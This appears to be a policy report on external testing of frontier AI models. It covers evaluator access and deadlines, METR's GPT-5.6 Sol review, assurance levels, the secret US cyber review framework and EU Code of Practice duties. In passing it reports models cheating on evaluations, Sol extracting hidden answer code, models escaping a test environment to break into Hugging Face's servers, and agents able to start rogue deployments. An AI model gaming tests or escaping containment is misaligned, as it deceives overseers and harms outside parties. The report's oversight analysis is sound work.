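The developer also sets the time limit. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

Evaluators given three weeks or less mostly have to rely on existing tests. They seldom have time to design new ones, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons. *Expanding External Access* therefore proposes a minimum of 20 business days, which AL3 would extend. It describes AL2 as offering a longer window than AL1, but sets the same minimum for both.

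Besides delaying release, a longer evaluation period can make the results less relevant to the released model. A developer that wants to give evaluators a month before release has to hand over the model a month early and may keep changing it in the meantime. The evaluator then produces a more thorough report on a version that nobody will use. A practical compromise would be to start with an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one, if the contract leaves time for this.

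### What OpenAI asks evaluators to report

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026. Much of its advice concerns the "harness", the prompts, tools, memory and other software around a model that let it carry out a task. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report five things besides a description of the test's content:

- the claim they are testing, such as how much a model can do or how well its safeguards hold up;
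- the system they tested, including its tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget, in attempts, computing time and cost;
- how they tried to draw out the model's full ability;
- how they checked for problems that could distort the score.

Good evidence supports this advice. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A report that gave only the score at 10 million tokens would have made the model look much less capable. In METR's tests, GPT-5.4 at first appeared able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but METR's reviewers found that it had gained some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

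OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding agent. It reasons that customers are likely to use the models this way and that a cruder setup could hide what they can do. The request is sensible, though it gives the developer some influence over the test conditions. An evaluator can limit that influence by also testing with its own setup and reporting both sets of results.

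OpenAI's list doesn't cover the agreement behind the test. Evaluators could follow it fully without revealing who picked the risks, how many days they had or whether the company could block the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, recommending that auditors define their own measures and criteria and disclose their financial relationships with the company. From its second assurance level upwards, auditors should also disclose the terms of their engagement.

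### Who approves the report

Evaluators keep information confidential long before there is a report to approve. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects the developer's plans, but if a developer cancels an evaluation partway through, outsiders may never know that it began.

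In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with an unusually candid note about the terms.

| Subject | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|
| Version | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails |
| Access | Queries to both versions, and Sol's raw reasoning |
| Information | A guide to setting up Codex, answers to METR's questionnaire, reports of internal incidents and other benchmark scores |
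| Time allowed | Not stated |
| Confidentiality | A standard non-disclosure agreement |
| Review before publication | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text |
| Power to stop publication | OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information |
| Effect of the review | METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of it |

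METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and would leave the conclusions alone. METR considers this kind of review reasonable because developers would otherwise share less, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had attached a similar notice about approval to its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

OpenAI's legal power mattered because METR's own test was inconclusive. METR was trying to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete 50% of the time. Sol cheated more than any public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours with a very large margin of error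 if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing the conclusion that depended on them. There is no sign that it tried to, but METR needed OpenAI for both part of the evidence on the main question and permission to publish its interpretation.

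The companies in METR's February and March pilot had less power over the final text. They could not veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week ahead only as a courtesy. But they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. Until they approved the use of that information, they could also leave the pilot, and METR would not reveal that they had left.

If companies can withdraw silently, a report can mislead readers even when everything in it is accurate. Suppose that six companies join such an exercise and the two with the weakest controls drop out. Readers of the report on the other four will get too favourable a picture of the industry. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but readers cannot rule it out, whereas they would have learned something from a visible refusal to take part.

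METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Even so, it concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them hard to shut down. The companies were evidently willing to accept an uncomfortable finding about all of them, but it is less clear whether they would accept one that singled out a single company.

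Evaluators can also show how their reviews changed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, it published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Both came with an appendix on the process and the differences between them. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before the developer responded, which is more informative than an assurance that the developer had no influence.

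### Public institutes that test by agreement

A government institute may have more money and security expertise than a private evaluator, but it still needs the developer's cooperation if it has no legal power to demand access to a model. The UK AI Security Institute is the largest example. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

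The institute's size and official status seem to help it get access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. The two institutes found problems that the developers fixed before release. This is good evidence that outside testing can be useful, although developers accept fixing a flaw more easily than postponing a product. Official status did not guarantee enough time for testing, as the institute's short test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows.

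Governments also cooperate on testing through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, an informal group they set up in 2024. Its members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission. Nine members announced a joint evaluation of AI agents in July 2025, and that December the network changed its name to the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Each government tends to concentrate on risks that match its own priorities and expertise. This can widen the range of risks examined, but no single member is responsible for covering any that are missed.

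Public institutes don't necessarily publish more than private evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that governments seldom reported on their tests in detail. It singled out the UK institute for sharing a relatively large, though still limited, amount about its methods and findings.

### How much confidence a test deserves

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses "audit" to mean checking a developer's claims and practices against relevant standards, using non-public information about the whole company. This is more demanding than most current testing. The paper found that existing assessments mostly covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception, and usually examined single uses of a model rather than long-running work.

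The main problem the paper addresses is that an assessment can be accurate about what it examined but still misleading about the company, for example because it left out a riskier internal model. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers judge how far such errors remain possible.

| Level | Typical engagement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the developer's safety measures | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to reveal, and anything the company conceals |
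| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with internal records and interviews across the company | Negligence, and favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
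| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

These assurance levels are easy to confuse with the access levels proposed in the same month. An access level describes what an evaluator may use, while an assurance level describes how much trust the evaluator's conclusion deserves. Neither is a safety rating, so an auditor at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's protections are very poor.

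The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, and nobody yet has all the technology they require. These sums are small for a leading developer, so a shortage of skilled people and companies' reluctance to open their records seem more likely to limit audits than money.

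The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably do some of the auditing it calls for. That is a reason for caution about how much auditing it recommends, but much less so about its account of evaluators' current access, because these staff have had to work with that access.

METR has been reluctant to call itself an auditor. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. But *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. The two descriptions are compatible only because an AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Readers who associate the word "audit" with a company's annual accounts will expect considerably more verification.

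Outside evaluators have gained deeper access since the paper came out. The paper reported only one known interview with a developer's staff in such an assessment. A METR researcher has since spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, in a project that a member of Anthropic's staff initiated. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, which examined internal protections that someone testing only the public product could not have reached.

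### Testing without permission

Researchers can test a released product without an invitation by using it as ordinary customers, but they have to accept the developer's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid getting around safeguards or extracting information about how a model works, which is much of what a red team does. A researcher who breaks them may lose their account and worry about being sued.

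Researchers can answer some questions better by testing without the developer's invitation. For example, a criminal might split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and send them from several accounts. To find out whether the developer would notice, a researcher has to do the same from ordinary accounts. If the developer knows about the test and exempts those accounts from its usual checks, the test can't show whether those checks work. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests that legal protection may matter more than special access for this kind of work.

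Such protection, known as a safe harbour, is a developer's commitment or a legal rule that people won't be punished for research done in good faith. The paper calls on developers and policymakers to create safe harbours for safety research and auditing. It borrows the idea from computer security, where companies have long allowed outsiders to look for flaws and often pay them for what they find.

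The main objection is that an attacker who gets caught could claim to be a researcher. The paper therefore proposes protecting only those who follow established good practice, and it warns against leaving nobody liable when someone is harmed. Requiring researchers to register with the developer beforehand would make them easier to identify, but would also show the developer which accounts to watch. An independent body could perhaps hold the register and confirm a researcher's identity only after the developer had detected their activity.

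A safe harbour would let researchers choose their own questions and publish the answers without a developer's approval, but it would not give them earlier or deeper access.

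## How the US government decides which models it reviews and for what

The US government tests some models by agreement with their developers, and it now runs a separate review for models that are unusually good at hacking. President Trump ordered this review on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind a private company only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. This order relies on no particular statute.

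The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. They have published neither the threshold for review nor its rules. Outsiders have had to piece together the review's scope from the order, reporters' unnamed sources and a list of documents that the government refused to release.

### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order gives the job to the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military systems, and Homeland Security acts through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments had to build a five-step process.

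1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. They use it to set a threshold. A model that meets the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
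5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The director of the NSA makes the decision in the second step and must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House post), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department of War.

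In the order's text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as coming before public release. Trusted partners may then have the model to themselves for a while, so the government could see it well over 30 days before the public does. The government had considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary.

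The order settles only one of the eight choices that make up a test's scope, the risk area, and it names the official who decides the threshold. It doesn't specify what the government should test once it has a model, whether the safeguards should be on, or what happens if the results are alarming. Under the order, officials could spend the 30 days looking for ways to misuse the model or using it to find and fix flaws in government software.

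The order uses the word "classified" only for the benchmarking process, which includes the threshold. It doesn't use the word for the framework, the rules by which developers submit models and partners get access. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework, so the administration can keep it private without violating the order.

### What is known about the framework

An unnamed White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline but would not describe its contents, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. What they asked for and whether the government changed anything as a result are not public.

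The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google also attended. Companies that were not invited had no way to learn the rules.

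Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August, which relies on several unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They described a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

According to their account, the government would store the models in high-security environments, log everyone who used them and limit which employees had access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review. At the meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. That would avoid testing an early checkpoint that nobody will use, but it leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the government finds.

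Axios and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) both reported that the framework excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Mitchell added that officials were considering whether to end the exemption. An exemption has some logic, since a government can't recall an open model or limit it to trusted partners once it is out. But that is also a reason to review such a model before its release.

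The order defines a covered model by its score on hacking tests. If reporters' accounts are right, the framework instead uses two broader terms and adds an exemption that isn't in the order. Some hypothetical models show where the two definitions give different results.

| Invented model | Under the order's cyber threshold | Under the framework as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, among the best at hacking | Covered | Covered |
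| Closed, poor at hacking, able to help make a biological weapon | Not covered | Unclear, because it could be a national security risk |
| Closed, very good at hacking, several months behind the best models overall | Covered if it scores high enough | Perhaps not, if "state-of-the-art" means the best available |
| Open, among the best at hacking | Covered | Not covered |

The third model matters because a hacking tool is still dangerous after a better one comes out. A fixed threshold would continue to cover it, but a "state-of-the-art" standard rises as competitors release better models. Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced systems. The classified benchmarks may address this by setting a minimum score for every closed model, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

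Even for the first model, the developer chooses whether to take part. A test of how well a model can hack also doesn't measure whether it would hack without being told to. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit filed in a lawsuit over the framework, points out that independent evaluators working on this kind of failure can't know whether the government tests for it.

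### CAISI and the risks besides hacking

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the main federal body testing new models. It is part of the Commerce Department and the American counterpart of the UK AI Security Institute. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had let CAISI test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers had recently agreed to do the same.

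Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department is among those consulted on the design of the benchmarks and the framework, acting through the director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops technical standards. But the NSA director doesn't have to consult the department or NIST about the threshold, which is the most important decision in the process.

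The order's text doesn't forbid CAISI to test models or publish its findings, and it sets no rules for CAISI's reports. CAISI could still examine biological risks, for example, under its own agreements. But the order moves the government's formal judgement about hacking into a classified process, and the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". If CAISI and the NSA reached different conclusions about a model, the public might see CAISI's report and never learn that the NSA disagreed.

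The James Madison Institute cites an alternative proposal, by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, that would have left CAISI at the centre. Developers would have shared a model with CAISI a few weeks before release if it had materially new abilities. This would have needed no new law and would have kept the work in a body with experience of it. But it would have depended just as much on developers' cooperation, and CAISI may know less than the NSA about how foreign states attack computer systems.

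For risks other than hacking, the administration has mostly turned to the companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. President Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

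The commitment isn't legally binding. On 3 December, its signatories and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Because the companies will hire the auditors, what the auditors examine will depend on private contracts, as it does in outside evaluations now.

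### The fight over the framework's text

To get the framework published, Protect Democracy (2026) filed requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sent them to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The group asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the administration launched in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws.

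The cyber office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy (2026) appealed the next day, and on 1 September it sued all four agencies. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Protect Democracy asked the court to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. It argued that new models were going through the review in the meantime, so a win after the usual delays would come too late to be of much use.

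Protect Democracy argues that the order classifies only the benchmarks and the threshold, which its lawsuit does not seek, and that the White House has largely conceded this. In August, the unnamed official told Axios that the administration wasn't going to "broadcast" documents to the whole world merely because they were unclassified.

On 9 September, 28 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right (Gold, 2026). They accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. Part of their worry was that companies that had seen the rules could prepare for them, putting smaller rivals that hadn't at a disadvantage.

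The science office then produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026) published some of them on 15 September in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and found that the office had blacked out nearly everything of interest. He learned little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy agreed with the government to narrow its request to four kinds of record: the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. Six weeks later the government refused to release any of them. The Information first reported the refusal on 2 November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

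The refusal is dated 30 October and came with an index that describes each withheld record and the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a little-known site that follows AI disputes, goes through the index in detail. The index covers 30 records totaling 60 pages.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged communications within government |
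| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications within government |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The index shows that the framework is a finished document of only seven pages, so it is unlikely to contain detailed test procedures. It also shows that the government drew up the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received, so developers seem to put forward their own customers for approval. When asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft executive order that includes a discussion of authorities with the Justice Department's lawyers. The government listed nothing about the terms of GOLD EAGLE.

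Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November.

### The government's case for secrecy

The government argues that releasing the withheld national security information "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This argument is most convincing for the names of the trusted partners. A published list would show foreign intelligence services which organisations had a powerful hacking tool before anyone else, and so where to try to steal it. It would also reveal developers' customers.

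But those are reasons to withhold the partners' names, not the criteria for choosing them. Without the criteria, nobody can tell whether the choice was fair. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of an administration that grants early access to its own party's national committee but not to the other party's. The think tank has no evidence that this has happened, but with both the names and the criteria secret, there would be little chance of finding out.

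The case for withholding the framework itself is weaker. The national security exemption in the Freedom of Information Act covers properly classified material, and that is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified the document later, the official may have spoken loosely, or the seven pages may include parts of the classified threshold. The last possibility would justify removing those parts and releasing the rest, but the government says it can't separate out anything.

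The government's claim of privilege is also open to question. The privilege for internal deliberation exists so that officials can speak frankly. It normally covers drafts and advice, and applies much less to a finished policy that the government is using with outsiders. The administration had also gone over this policy with several companies. The separate privilege for presidential communications may fit better, though a judge who could read the document could decide that better than anyone who has seen only the index.

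A critique of the order in Tech Policy Press contrasts it with federal reviews for drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts or experts can eventually examine. The comparison is imperfect because published AI tests, unlike drug trials, could show an enemy how to attack a power grid. Still, regulators publish the rules of drug approval while protecting manufacturers' trade secrets. The government could similarly publish the AI framework's rules on who may apply, how long the review takes and who decides, and keep the tests in a classified annex.

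### Should one office set the threshold and apply it?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and makes the final decision about which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake, which makes the decisions less credible.

The order is a little less clear than the federation's reading of it. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold and adds that the NSA director shall make "such a determination", which, read strictly, covers only the threshold. A separate clause has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an office. The federation's reading is the natural one, since the agency that holds the classified tests is likely to run them, but the unpublished framework could have made someone else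 responsible for deciding whether a model qualifies.

Axios reports that several officials will conduct the review, but that doesn't resolve the federation's concern either. The concern is about the earlier decision on whether a model qualifies for review. The NSA director must consult other officials on that decision. Consulting them may reveal errors, but they can't overrule the director, and most of them also work in national security.

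If the NSA wrongly puts a harmless model above the threshold, the developer has a reason to object and may get to see the assessment. An error would be much harder to spot if the NSA put a dangerous model below the threshold, because the developer could release it sooner and would have no reason to complain, and nobody else would know that the NSA had assessed it. A second assessor would be most useful for catching this kind of error, which is the more dangerous one.

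The federation proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure facilities and cybersecurity experience, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on money from AI developers. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

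Research centres would be an improvement on a single office checking its own work, and the tests wouldn't have to be made public. The centres don't rely on developers, but they would be less independent of the Department of War, which would choose them and pays for much of their work. A centre that kept contradicting the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. This risk would be smaller if the centre reported its disagreements to someone outside the department, such as the congressional intelligence committees. The federation's main proposal doesn't include such reporting.

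An extra assessor would also take time, which the federation considers manageable because the contracts and staff are already in place. That is plausible if the centres start while a model is still in development, but less so if a developer comes with a nearly finished model and a release date, as officials have reportedly encouraged companies to do.

Publishing partner criteria seems easier to adopt because it needs no new assessor and reveals no test. It would also address the most obvious complaint about favouritism. Neither part of the plan would widen the review beyond hacking.

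### How voluntary is the review?

The review is formally voluntary. Section 3 of the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But what happened to Anthropic ten days after the president signed the order makes it unclear whether a developer can safely decline.

On 12 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law, which the government had never used to control access to an AI model. The Brennan Center (2026) described the directive as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. In practice, everyone lost access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, presumably because Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from the rest in time. The government first let undisclosed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all controls on 30 June.

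The government issued the directive under a different law, before the agencies had finished the framework, so this was not a review under the order. The disclaimer offers developers little reassurance because it limits only what Section 3 authorises, not the government's other powers.

OpenAI released the next major model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The wider release followed on 9 July, after Axios reported that the administration had approved it. The government's messages to companies about trusted partners begin on 25 June, the day before the limited launch. The government was therefore approving early users more than a month before it finished its framework for doing so.

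Critics on both left and right call this licensing in practice. They argue that although no single step amounts to a licence, a company that has watched a rival lose its best products in ninety minutes will treat the government's next request as an order. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, made this argument on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Conner developed it at greater length for the Center for American Progress, on the left, and repeated it in the legal publication Lawfare. In the Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

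The government may not be able to turn this into a lasting system. Mandatory licensing would need statutory authority, and courts would quickly intervene without it, according to an analysis in Just Security. Export rules are a poor fit for the June directive, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay. The government could instead have put the models on the list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered their weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025.

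These legal objections are probably right, but they may not help a developer much. A company that considered such a directive unlawful would still have to shut down its models first and sue afterwards, losing customers in the meantime, so the threat can work even if the government would lose the case. The order also gives the company nothing to rely on in court, because its closing section rules out any enforceable rights.

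But the evidence for licensing in practice is limited mainly to two cases from a single month, both before the framework existed. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. OpenAI could have had its own reasons to cooperate, since a cautious launch is reasonable for a model with strong hacking abilities. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, according to Forlini, who mentions no threat or directive in that case.

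The review process also differs from a typical licensing system because a company can avoid review by releasing its model openly. This option is of little use to a developer whose income depends on keeping its best model closed.

A better test of whether the review is voluntary would be how the government treats a developer that declines it and releases a powerful closed model anyway. "Voluntary" would be accurate if the developer faced no consequences, while another export directive would prove the critics right. But the administration won't disclose which companies take part or which models qualify, so outsiders may not be able to recognise such a case.

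Developers would in some ways be better off with an actual licensing law, because they would know the criteria in advance and could appeal a refusal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a similar law that would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. This would give the executive branch an explicit power that it may not have today, which the think tank accepts in return for public rules.

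## What laws and codes require and what they leave to developers

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws state publicly which developers they cover, whereas the threshold for review under Executive Order 14409 is classified. None of the laws requires official approval before a developer releases a model. They name at least some of the risks that developers must assess, and they require developers to report on the assessment. Developers make most of the decisions about how to carry out the assessment, such as which tests to run on which checkpoint.

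### The four risks that Europe fixes

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those whose advanced abilities could cause harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission's AI Office could start enforcing them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

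The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that provides more. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission describes the Code's safety and security chapter as relevant to only a small number of companies. *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years unless the Commission updated it.

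ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, but they decide which of these their model poses.

The fixed list seems to have changed at least one developer's scope. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework, but it included manipulation in the one it wrote to comply with the law. However, the Code also requires measurable "risk tiers", or levels of ability, for each of the four listed risks, and OpenAI still has none for manipulation. This seems to conflict with the Code, which allows other criteria only for risks outside the list, though the AI Office might take a more lenient view.

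Developers set the tiers, but at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, and the developer must leave a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. A signatory must assess the risk from biological weapons, for example, but it decides how much help with making one is too much.

The developer also chooses the tests. The Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. It lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies as examples but requires none of them. This flexibility is sensible, since a test that lawmakers chose in 2025 could easily be too simple for a model released in 2026. But an official who thinks a test was poor must first establish what the state of the art was.

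### When Europe requires an outside evaluator

Signatories must use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" as well as their own staff, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer can do without external evaluators if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't secure one after reasonable efforts. Evaluators are scarce, so some developers may search honestly and find nobody. They must justify this to the AI Office, and that requirement should discourage half-hearted searches.

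The developer chooses the evaluator and explains the choice to the AI Office. The developer must also provide "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't define that word, but it gives examples, including access to the model's internal activity, its written-out reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Because these are examples and not a minimum, a developer could offer less and still call it appropriate. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* tries to define the term more precisely with three levels of access.

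The rules for testing after release are more specific. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable public version of the model, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning of both where it is available. Models that count as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer, are exempt. Signatories can't train on these tests without permission, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They also can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as findings that would themselves increase the risk.

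This is a form of the safe harbour that *Frontier AI Auditing* called for, and it would resolve several of evaluators' complaints about private contracts. But developers write the selection criteria and choose among the applicants. The Code doesn't clearly protect a researcher who tests the model after the developer has turned them down.

### What the AI Office learns and what the public learns

A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. In it, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. The report also has to include:

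- all evaluation results that help to explain the systemic risks, with the tasks, scoring and elicitation methods;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the differences between the versions on the market;
- the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators had;
- any available reports by outside evaluators, or a justification for not using one.

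The developer can redact this report only where national security law requires it. The random samples are especially useful because the developer can't choose flattering examples, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer doesn't have to list the tests it chose not to run, although an official could work out many of them from this much detail.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under the Code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary", with "high-level descriptions" of the results and protections. AI Frontiers considers even this a significant improvement, because several companies had not published any safety framework. But a developer's summary could omit how much access the outside evaluator had, which the AI Office would know.

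The AI Office doesn't get a developer's framework or test results early enough to influence the tests. A developer with a new framework must confirm it at least two weeks before release and send it to the office within five business days of confirming it. A developer that uses all the time allowed can send the framework about a week before release and the results on release day. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office has received an interim version and considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

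### The Commission's power to run its own tests

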